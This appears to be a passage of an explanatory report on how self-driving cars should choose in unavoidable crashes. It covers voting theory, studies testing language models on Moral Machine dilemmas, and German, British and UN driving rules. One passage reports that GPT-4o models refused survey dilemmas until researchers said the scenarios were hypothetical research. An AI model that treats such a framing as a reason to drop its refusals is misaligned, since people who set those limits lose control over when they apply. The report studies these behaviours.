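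Flanigan and Si also point out that some priorities concern the car's whole pattern of decisions. For example, a voter may not want the harm to fall disproportionately on one group. What this priority implies in one dilemma depends on what the car does in all the others, so voters' answers to separate dilemmas may not reveal it, however many they answer.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Even if every voter had clear and stable preferences, combining those preferences would be difficult. Suppose a car can brake in lane, swerve onto the verge or swerve into the oncoming lane, and three equally large groups rank these options as follows.

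| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brake | Verge | Oncoming lane |
| B | Verge | Oncoming lane | Brake |
| C | Oncoming lane | Brake | Verge |

Groups A and C prefer braking to steering onto the verge, so braking wins that comparison by two to one. Groups A and B prefer the verge to the oncoming lane, and groups B and C prefer the oncoming lane to braking. So whichever option the car takes, there is another that two thirds of voters prefer.

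Holding the vote in rounds only hides the problem, because whoever sets the order of the rounds picks the winner. If the first round is between braking and the verge, braking wins and then loses to the oncoming lane. If it is between the verge and the oncoming lane, the verge wins and then loses to braking.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings have problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Arrow's Theorem*, sets out five requirements that a procedure might reasonably have to meet:

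- It can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces an ordering of the options, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
- The order of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.

By Arrow's theorem, no procedure based on rankings meets all five requirements when there are at least three options and more than one voter. Majority voting on pairs fails the second requirement. A Borda count fails the last, because voters can reverse the order of two options by moving a third in their rankings.

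Averaging numerical weights avoids the theorem because it uses more information than rankings. Suppose each group in the example also scores the options.

| Group | Brake | Verge | Oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 12 |

The verge now wins, and the circle is gone. But if group C had used a scale from 0 to 20, its scores would be 16, 0 and 20, and braking would win with 26 points to 22 for the oncoming lane and 19 for the verge, even though nobody's ranking has changed. The totals are meaningful only if a point from group C represents the same strength of feeling as a point from group A.

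Economists have long disagreed about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow held that such a comparison "has no meaning", while Amartya Sen argued that using comparable measures of welfare may be justifiable.

Noothigattu and colleagues' system compares voters' preferences through the random utility formula. It puts all voters on one scale by giving everybody's scores the same variance of ½, so voters who choose more consistently get larger weights. A player who always spares the fitter of two adults gets a much larger weight for fitness than one who does so two times in three. But consistency is a doubtful measure of how strongly someone feels. A person can answer the same way every time and still think the matter trivial, or waver because they care deeply about both sides.

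### An average that nobody holds

Suppose 60% of voters give a child's youth a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it 0. The average weight is 0.6, which no voter gave. Suppose also that everyone gives each person saved a weight of 0.8, and the car must hit either one child or two adults.

The 60% give the child's youth a weight of 1 and the extra adult a weight of 0.8, so they would spare the child by a margin of 0.2. The other 40% would spare the adults by a margin of 0.8. A majority vote would spare the child, 60 to 40. With the average weights, youth counts for 0.6 and the extra adult for 0.8, so the car spares the adults.

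This result is defensible, because a majority with a slight preference gives way to a minority with a strong one. But it is not what most voters wanted, and the 98.2% test would not have revealed that. In the test's simulated votes, the majority, with a margin of 0.2, would spare the child 58% of the time, and the other 40% of voters would do so 21% of the time. The child would therefore get 43% of the simulated votes overall, and the test would count the averaged model's choice as correct.

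Noothigattu and colleagues suggested that a few models might summarise the voters more accurately than one. One model could have an age weight of 1 and another a weight of 0. However, their theorem would no longer apply, so the choice of voting rule would matter again.

Although the minority wins in this example, averaging tends to favour majorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed a simplified population of two groups, each with a single list of weights. They found that the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and that the share it wins falls as the groups' views move further apart. By their formulas, a 40% minority wins about 37% of the disputes if it disagrees with the majority in half of all cases, and about 26% if it disagrees in five cases out of six.

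The minority does worse if people answer strategically. In the example, the 60% could claim an age weight of 1.67 instead of 1, which would raise the average to 1. Feffer and colleagues showed that wherever their two groups reach a stable pair of strategies, the majority wins every dispute. They assumed people could report their weights directly. Moral Machine players could only answer dilemmas and had little reason to cheat, but they might have more reason if real cars depended on their answers.

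Feffer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The car could follow one randomly chosen voter. This gives each group its proportional share and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it might put someone with an extreme view in control. The car could instead use the median weight, which is harder to manipulate. In the example, the median is 1, so the 40% would have no influence.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voting method that protects minorities by giving them a veto. The method identifies the options society should find acceptable rather than a single winner. It can exclude an option because too few people approve of it, because a clearly better one exists, or because a cohesive minority strongly objects. Under the basic veto rule, a group can block an option if none of its members approve of it and all of them prefer a large enough share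 of the options to it. A group with 40% of the voters must prefer more than 60% of all the options to the one it blocks. If the car had ten possible manoeuvres, such a group could block the three it liked least.

The veto rule would stop a majority from imposing what a minority finds worst, but it leaves a shortlist, and the car still needs a way to choose from it. In the circular example, no coalition is large and united enough to block any of the three manoeuvres, so all three would stay on the list.

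### Choices that come before the vote

Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the designers of a voting system must make three kinds of decisions themselves: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). People could vote on each of these, but someone would first have to decide who takes part in that vote and how to count it. Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

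Noothigattu and colleagues counted the choices of people who had found a website and answered its dilemmas. They could instead have drawn a representative sample, or counted only residents of the country where the car drives. Baum also asks whether to count children, who cannot vote in elections but can be hit by cars. The choice of whom to count also matters in ordinary driving. A car that learned how fast to drive from its occupants would ignore the preferences of other people affected by its pollution. Baum cites a study in which programming alone changed a self-driving car's energy efficiency by 13%.

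Measuring people's values involves similar choices. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and either could be said to have learned her values. The setting in which people answer also matters. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of aggregation methods can fail to respect even unanimous preferences when they ignore context.

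The designer also chooses the features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that people may object to counting gender or profession. Removing a feature favors some voters over others. In the example above, a law forbidding cars to consider age would set the age weight to 0, which is exactly what the 40% wanted.

Every alternative to voting has the same problem, as Baum accepts. Somebody has to write a rule such as "brake in lane" or "minimise deaths", and decide whose deaths count. A fixed ethical view needs its own justification, and if one person chooses it, only that person has standing. Baum concludes that these decisions can matter more than whether a car uses voting.

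The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a fixed rule to a vote, but it does show that designers cannot stay neutral by leaving ethics to the public. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) similarly distinguishes applying an aggregation rule correctly from having the authority to choose it. In its study of software that makes recommendations to groups, two established rules produced different choices from the same individual ratings.

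One advantage of voting, as Halpern and Micha (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is that its theory makes the moral assumptions behind an aggregation method explicit, so that people can compare those assumptions. For example, Noothigattu and colleagues' formulas show exactly how the system weighs one voter against another, and anyone who objects to the equal variances or the simple average can propose a replacement.

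## Language models compared with the Moral Machine's average answers

The designers of a voting system decide whose preferences to collect, but a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, may pick up moral preferences that nobody chose with driving in mind. For example, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars.

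Engineers have begun to build driving systems on language models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys systems that combine camera images with language and produce a driving action or a planned path. It compares planners by how many metres their paths are from a recorded drive and how often they would collide. Neither measure shows whom a system would put at risk if it could not avoid a collision.

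Several researchers have given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports the largest such test. As evidence that driving might come to depend on these models, the paper cites a 2023 survey and a 2024 study on using them to write safety requirements, but neither is an example of a car that uses a language model to decide whom to spare.

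### From answers to a distance

The method comes from *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024). Each prompt described the two outcomes of a dilemma in words and asked which was better for autonomous driving. The model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

Some models refused to choose a case. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose one about 95% of the time, and a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did so about 80% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version almost never gave a usable answer. Takemoto excluded unusable answers from the analysis.

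The remaining answers yield the same nine average effects that Awad and colleagues calculated for human players. The distance between a model and the players is then

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

where m<sub>k</sub> is the model's effect for preference k and h<sub>k</sub> is the players' effect. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models this way. The table shows three of the nine effects for GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

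| Preference | GPT-4o | Players | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Younger over older | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.34, and the square root of 0.34 is 0.58. With all nine preferences, the distance for the GPT-4o models was mostly between 0.9 and 1.0.

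The measure treats a preference stronger than the players' the same as a weaker one. GPT-4o spared humans over pets in about 95% of dilemmas, compared with 80% for players. This adds as much to its distance from the players as sparing the young in only 60% of dilemmas instead of 75%, although few people would consider the stronger preference for humans a fault.

If a model tossed a coin for every dilemma, all nine of its effects would be 0, and its distance from the players would be about 1.2, calculated from their rounded effects. The median open-source model in Ahmad and Takemoto's study was also 1.2 away, so it was no closer to the players than the coin-tossing model would be. The closest model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, was 0.6 away.

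### Model size and its exceptions

For the 2026 study, Takemoto tested 75 configurations of models, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Most answered 10,000 dilemmas. Those that reason at length before answering got 5,000, because they take longer. The distance fell as size increased, roughly following a power law:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Here S is the number of parameters. The distance is 21% smaller for a model ten times as large (10<sup>−0.10</sup> ≈ 0.79), and halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). A logarithmic curve fitted almost as well (R² = 0.47), so the data support a slow decline more firmly than they support this particular law.

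One of Takemoto's fits, which allows for differences between model families, estimates that a typical model with 1 billion parameters is at a distance of about 1.4 from the Moral Machine's average answers, and one with 1 trillion is at about 0.7. The distances also varied less among larger models.

Reasoning at length also reduced the distance from the players' average answers, mainly in small models. The fitted coefficients imply a reduction of about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, about 9% for one with 100 billion, and none for one with 1,000 billion. Release date made no significant difference after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend.

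The exceptions are large. Ahmad and Takemoto found that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.8, while Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 at the same size. In the Llama 3.2 series, the model with 1 billion parameters was closer to the players than the one with 3 billion. The score of Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over successive versions, and GPT-4o was further from the players than GPT-4. Updating the language model could therefore change a car's stated preferences without the manufacturer intending it.

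### A target that may match nobody

Even a distance of zero would mean only that a model matches the average of people who disagree. Suppose again that 49% of players always spare the younger group and the rest ignore age. On age alone, every player is then about 0.5 from the average effect, so a model with a total distance of 0.3 would be closer to the average than any player.

Matching the nine effects doesn't guarantee matching answers, because two models can spare the young equally often overall but in different dilemmas. A large model's training data may also include the Moral Machine's findings. Takemoto argues that the data is unlikely to contain the exact scenarios, but text saying that most people favour the young would be enough to help a model match the average answers.

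Predicting what people prefer is also different from acting on it. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well a model predicts the answers of 492,921 Moral Machine players, grouped by country, when told to answer as a user of the website. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) also assigns the model personas, and varies them. Even if a model predicted every country's answers perfectly, someone would still have to choose which country's answers the car should follow.

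### Labels, order and language

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is laid out. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's first experiment and found a fault in the program that generated the dilemmas. Choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group in 75% of the dilemmas where the groups differed in size. It also spared the older group in about 75% of the dilemmas about age, and the pets in about 75% of those about species.

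A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favour larger groups, elderly people and pets, each with an effect of about 0.5. On the Moral Machine's six main characteristics alone, it would be about 1.7 from the players, further than the coin. This may explain some of the small models' large distances.

The 2026 scaling study reports following the 2024 method, so the same imbalance may affect it. If larger models depend less on labels, part of their apparent moral improvement may just come from responding to the question's content.

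Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and gave each one to several models in 16 formats. For example, they swapped the order of the cases or replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.61% of dilemmas. The researchers concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld.

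That conclusion is too sweeping for the larger model. Agreement across 16 formats is a strict test, and when the researchers kept the "Case" labels, changing the format altered 16% of its answers on average. People in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues changed their answers about as often, though between sessions rather than because of a label. The model was also fairly steady where people agree most. Changes of format altered 16% of its answers on choices between humans and pets and 22% on choices about numbers, but 70% on choices about gender. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be steadier.

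Evidence is mixed on whether the language used affects models' moral judgements. In an early test of 19 models in more than 100 languages, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) found that most did not agree strongly with human preferences, but that agreement was about as close in less common languages as in widely used ones. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) analysed models' explanations of their moral judgements and found that the weight given to different values changed with the language.

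The two findings are compatible, because a model can give different answers in two languages and be equally far from the players' average in both. For example, if the players' average effect for age were 0.5, a model with an effect of 0.2 in one language and 0.8 in another would differ from it by 0.3 in each. A car that used the model might then treat age differently depending on the language of its instructions.

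### Training a model towards a chosen preference

A designer can try to train chosen preferences into a model instead of accepting the ones it has. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), first released in July 2025. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

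Their examples came from a game and had nothing to do with cars. Two players choose in turn whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting can exploit a cooperative partner, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers defined two agents with one formula:

$$u = (1-\kappa)\,u_{\text{expected}} + \kappa\,u_{\text{same}}$$

The first term is the agent's payoff given how it expects the other player to behave, and the second is its payoff if the other player used the same strategy. The self-interested agent has κ = 0, while the moral agent has κ = 0.5, so the moral agent gives equal weight to the two terms and considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Each agent learned from 400 examples that spelled out the reasoning and the best strategy.

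Lu and colleagues then gave both agents and the original GPT-4o two of the surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues had given to people, with 200 sessions per survey. The models often refused at first, but answered once the researchers added an instruction explaining that the scenarios were hypothetical research with no real-world harm. A car cannot refuse in this way, because it keeps moving whether or not the model chooses. Answers given after that assurance may also be a poor guide to what a model would choose in traffic.

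All three models always chose killing one passenger to save ten pedestrians as the moral option, compared with 74% to 79% of people. The models' answers differed on which car to buy. The table shows the average likelihood of buying, from 0 to 100, in scenarios where the buyer rode with a family member or a coworker and 20 pedestrians were at risk. Lu and colleagues estimated the human figures in the first two rows from a chart.

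| Type of car and companion | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

The moral agent treated family and coworkers alike, which fits its training. The self-interested agent's ratings are harder to explain. It should have rated the car that protects it highly, but it rated that car at or near 0. Its average of 20 is also misleading. The ratings were spread as widely as that average allows, so it must have answered 100 in about 40 of the 200 sessions and 0 in the rest.

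Four hundred examples from a game about money were enough to change a model's answers about cars, although neither agent came to resemble people, and Lu and colleagues did not intend them to. A company could cause the same kind of change by accident if it trained a model for another task and then used it for driving.

### Pictures and steering

Self-driving cars use cameras to detect what is on the road, but most of these tests used text. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models that accept pictures the same dilemmas as a short text, a picture, or a detailed caption that the model had written from the picture. Comparing the picture with the caption separates the effect of seeing from the effect of extra detail.

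Given dilemmas as text, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chose to sacrifice one group for another about 10% of the time when this would lose ten lives for each one saved, and 60% of the time when it would save ten for each one lost. Given pictures, it did so 30% to 35% of the time, whatever the ratio. With pictures, most models' preferences for humans over animals and for the young over the old also shrank towards zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer when given text or captions but almost never when given pictures, although its choices about numbers were more consistent than those of most models.

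The results show that a model's closeness to the average human answers on text dilemmas may not carry over to a system that works from images. They don't show how a model would respond to a real street, because the pictures came from a game-like simulation and had the dilemma written on them, and many of the dilemmas did not involve traffic.

*CARE Drive* (2026) comes closer to ordinary driving by asking a vision-language model whether a car should overtake. The researchers added human reasons about safety, efficiency and comfort to the prompt. The model then became more likely to recommend overtaking when there was more time before a possible collision, and in many cases it recommended overtaking where experts preferred it. This approach states the values explicitly instead of relying on the model to have learned them, but the model still only recommends an action.

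A recommendation to swerve doesn't specify how sharply to turn, how hard to brake or what to do if the tyres lose grip. It may also come too late. Ahmad and Takemoto point out that a car has milliseconds to decide, and that the large models closest to human answers are too slow. They suggest training a smaller, faster model to reproduce a large one's judgements. An engineer who did so would need to test how the smaller model drives, because the measured distance between the large model's answers and the players' would not apply to it.

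## German and British law: what a car must do instead of copying a driver

A manufacturer's cars must obey the law of the country where they drive, whatever baseline the manufacturer prefers. German law restricts the grounds on which a car may harm one person instead of another, and British law sets a standard of driving that the car must meet. Both countries have declined to use the ordinary driver as the model.

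### The German commission's rules for unavoidable accidents

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop, to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. It wanted cars to drive defensively so that dilemmas would not arise, but it also set out what should happen when they do:

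- Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property.
- A car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

The commission had some difficulty even with the rule that people take priority over property, because property damage can lead to injuries. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and damaging the power grid might black out a city. The commission kept the rule because a car could follow it and because it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

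The commission held that no programming of a choice between one life and another could be ethically beyond question. Its reasoning depends on German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court that looks back at the emergency may decide that he was not to blame. A car that copied the driver would be copying an act that is unlawful even when the driver is excused, and that excuse does not apply to software written in advance.

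The commission also worried about personal freedom. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead, and the only way to avoid them is to go over a cliff. A driver who steers over the cliff decides about his own life, but if the software does it, somebody else has made that decision for him, even if it is the right one.

Both arguments are good reasons to distrust any program that chooses between lives, but the car on the hillside still has to do something.

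### When fewer victims is a reason

The ban on offsetting victims follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the military shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments.

The commission thought programming a car was different in one respect, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. On this argument, software that reduces the number of victims could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally.

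That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the cars in a city face 1,000 emergencies, each involving one person in one lane and three in the other, and the three are ahead of the car half the time. Cars that always stay in lane kill 2,000 people, and cars that always choose the lane with fewer people kill 1,000. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, choosing the lane with fewer people halves everyone's risk. But if the lone people are all cyclists and the groups are all pedestrians, deaths among cyclists rise from 500 to 1,000, while deaths among pedestrians fall from 1,500 to zero. Real traffic is somewhere in between, so a rule that saves more people overall may still leave some of them worse off.

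The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It saw a possible exception where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them the car can save. Its members could not agree on this exception and recommended further study.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to let driverless vehicles operate regularly in approved areas. Section 1e sets out the technical equipment they need. This includes an accident-avoidance system, which in translation must meet three conditions:

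- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance, with the protection of human life having the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it provides for no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

These conditions are binding, because a vehicle that does not meet them cannot get an operating permit, but they cover less than the commission's rules. Section 1e does not mention offsetting victims against one another, protecting people who have no part in traffic, or the number of people at risk. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic, so the wording does not stop a car from sparing the larger group, although the constitutional principle behind the 2006 judgment might.

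German law conflicts with public preferences most clearly on age. Suppose a car must hit either a girl of 8 or a man of 75 and is equally likely to kill either. Moral Machine players usually spared the young, so a voting system trained on their choices would probably spare the girl. A car that complies with section 1e must ignore their ages and use some other basis, such as which lane it is already in. It must also ignore the players' preferences for women, fit people and people of high status.

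The commission's rules also conflict with the choice most drivers made in the second Osnabrück experiment, where they mounted the pavement and hit one man to save two people. The man was in no danger until the driver turned towards him, so hitting him looks like the kind of offsetting the commission prohibited.

Age is also a problem when the risks are unequal, because an impact is more likely to kill an older person. Suppose that at a certain speed the man has a 25% chance of dying and the girl a 10% chance. Software that uses these figures to minimise deaths will hit the girl, whereas software that assumes the same risk for everyone will treat the two alike. The first program uses age only to estimate harm, which section 1e requires the system to reduce, but the girl is still hit because she is younger. The wording leaves unclear whether this counts as weighting by a personal characteristic.

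### Whether law should override the majority

The best argument for the German rule is that equal protection would be worth little if a majority could vote it away. If cars favoured the young, older people would face a slightly higher risk on every street because of their age, which they cannot change. The rule may also conflict less with public opinion than the Moral Machine suggests, since most people in Bigman and Gray's first study chose to treat young and old equally when given that option.

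One argument against the rule is that the backlash Awad and colleagues expected when a car first sacrifices a child could delay safer cars and so lead to more deaths.

Another objection is based on the commission's own reasoning about risks that people share in advance. A rule that favours the young would protect each person early in life and expose them later, so over a lifetime it could treat everybody alike. It would also save more years of life. The objection has some force, but people who are already old when the cars arrive would face the added risk without ever having had the protection.

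Critics could also ask why 14 experts should overrule millions of players. That objection applies to the commission's rules on offsetting, which remain recommendations, but not to the ban on weighing personal characteristics, which an elected parliament enacted. The case for that ban is strongest for gender, fitness and status, where large majorities agreed with it. Reasonable people can still disagree about whether to ban weighing age.

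### The careful and competent driver in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. Before a car may drive itself without a human monitoring it, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. To judge safety, the secretary must take account of a statement of safety principles. The ambition behind those principles, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), is that the cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also requires the principles to aim for safer roads overall.

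British law already used the phrase to define the offence of careless driving, which a person commits by falling below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had considered two alternatives: requiring a car to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or requiring it only to be safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to their consultation wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

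The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, argues against using the average driver as the standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or capable but careless. Suppose attentive drivers cover 90% of miles and have one serious crash per 10 million miles, while the others cover 10% and have 11 per 10 million. The average is then two crashes per 10 million miles (0.9 + 1.1), so a car that matched it would crash twice as often as an attentive driver.

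The department also rejected a standard higher than careful and competent. Some respondents wanted one because a computer does not get tired and can react faster than a person. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that one would put extra requirements on manufacturers and delay cars that could already make roads safer. This is a reasonable argument for not raising the standard yet, but not for keeping it at a human level once the cars can do better.

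### Ten principles and no numerical target

The draft's ten principles cover obeying traffic law, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, behaving predictably, improving safety for everyone, interacting safely with other road users and with emergency services, staying within the system's limits, and suiting the territory where the car drives.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Serious crashes are rare, so small trials cannot measure them reliably. If human drivers had one serious crash per 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. The department therefore proposes to test behaviour, and expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers.

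Under the tenth principle, which comes closest to defining a baseline, any data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. This excludes bad driving but doesn't select for skill, since a nervous beginner can be sober, attentive and law-abiding. The department reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, in an assessment it is considering, sets a higher standard, defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

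Two of the principles concern who gets hurt. A car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and to others, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. It should also be considerate around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne set out their law firm's objection that both principles are too weak. The firm wanted cars to be required to take active steps to minimise risk, and thought "considerate" sounded like a lower standard than careful and competent.

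A British car may therefore need to recognise age to slow down near children, while Germany's section 1e forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. The two rules are compatible, because driving more slowly past a school protects children without shifting the danger to an older person. A car could use age to set its speed and ignore it when choosing between victims, but its designers would have to keep the two decisions separate.

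### Britain at the end of 2026

The principles are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. In October the industry body techUK, which supports the proposed standard, wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department still had to analyse the responses and Parliament had to approve the final statement. techUK expected the remaining consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year.

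The British government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, a pilot scheme allows cars with no human driver on public roads. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* reports that applicants must already show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Services that carry paying passengers also need a permit, and those in London need the consent of the city's transport authority.

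London's first robotaxi service did not use this route. Its cars run on software from the British company Wayve, and passengers book them through Uber. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that the cars were licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law required a human in the car and the driverless permits remained unused. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had planned to start a fully driverless service in London by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*.

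### How the United Nations puts the standard into numbers

The United Nations uses the same standard. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully self-driving vehicles, which is expected to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulation requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the Department for Transport's consultation.

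The new regulation, number 185, does not require a particular method of comparison. Under draft guidance summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard. They could use a reference model, which is a computer model of a human driver facing the same situation as the car, or test for particular behaviours. The guidance does not favour either approach.

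Regulation 157, which is older, does contain numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and it uses reference models to sort potential crashes. The car should avoid any crash that the model avoids, and has only to make the others less severe.

One of these models describes a driver who reacts when another car cuts in. It works in steps:

1. The driver notices the other car once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
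2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide in less than 2 seconds.
4. The braking reaches 7.6 metres per second every second after 0.6 seconds and stays there.

Suppose the modelled driver is travelling at 108 km/h, and a car at 72 km/h starts to cut in. The gap closes by 10 metres every second. It shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver brakes, by about 5.5 metres more while the braking builds up, and by about 4 metres more before the speeds match. If the gap was more than about 21 metres when the driver noticed the other car, the crash counts as preventable under the model. A computer that reacted in 0.2 seconds could avoid a crash from about 11.5 metres. A car could therefore meet the benchmark and still hit someone it was physically able to avoid, unless another rule required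 more.

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) criticised this kind of model because it either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas a defensive driver slows gently before an emergency develops. The paper instead proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, which predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger. Regulation 157 now includes this model as well.

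*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in the United States. In each one, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the events from video and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

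| Result | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking (m/s²) | 7.6 | 6 |
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | Later in 27 | Earlier in 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its reaction time stays the same however urgent the situation is. The Fuzzy Safety Model instead reacted too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away. A car judged against this model might fail for not avoiding a crash that no human would have foreseen.

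The sample included only human drivers who had avoided a crash, which makes them look good. Olleja and colleagues think this matters little, because only 3 of the 685 events they started with were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers suspect that the group was average or worse. If so, a model that brakes later than these drivers did represents a careful and competent driver poorly. The regulation offers both models as versions of the same driver, but their typical timing differs by more than a second.

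### What a split-second choice still needs

The German ban and the British standard cover different faults. A fleet could have an excellent safety record and still steer towards the older of two pedestrians. Section 1e forbids this, but an average crash rate would not reveal it. Deleting age from the software may not prevent it, because a learning system could respond to height or posture instead. An inspector could test for this by running pairs of simulated emergencies that differ only in a pedestrian's age. A car that treats everyone equally but brakes a second late would satisfy the German ban on weighing personal characteristics but fail the British standard.

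Neither country's rules fully settle what the car should do on the street with the parked van. Suppose braking in lane gives the child a 20% chance of dying, while steering into the van gives the passenger a 10% chance and the child a 3% chance. In Germany, damage to the van matters less than either life, and the child's age must not affect the decision. The goal of reducing total harm favours steering into the van. But the commission also held that nobody should have to sacrifice their own life for others, and neither the commission nor section 1e specifies whether a 10% risk is too much to impose on a passenger.

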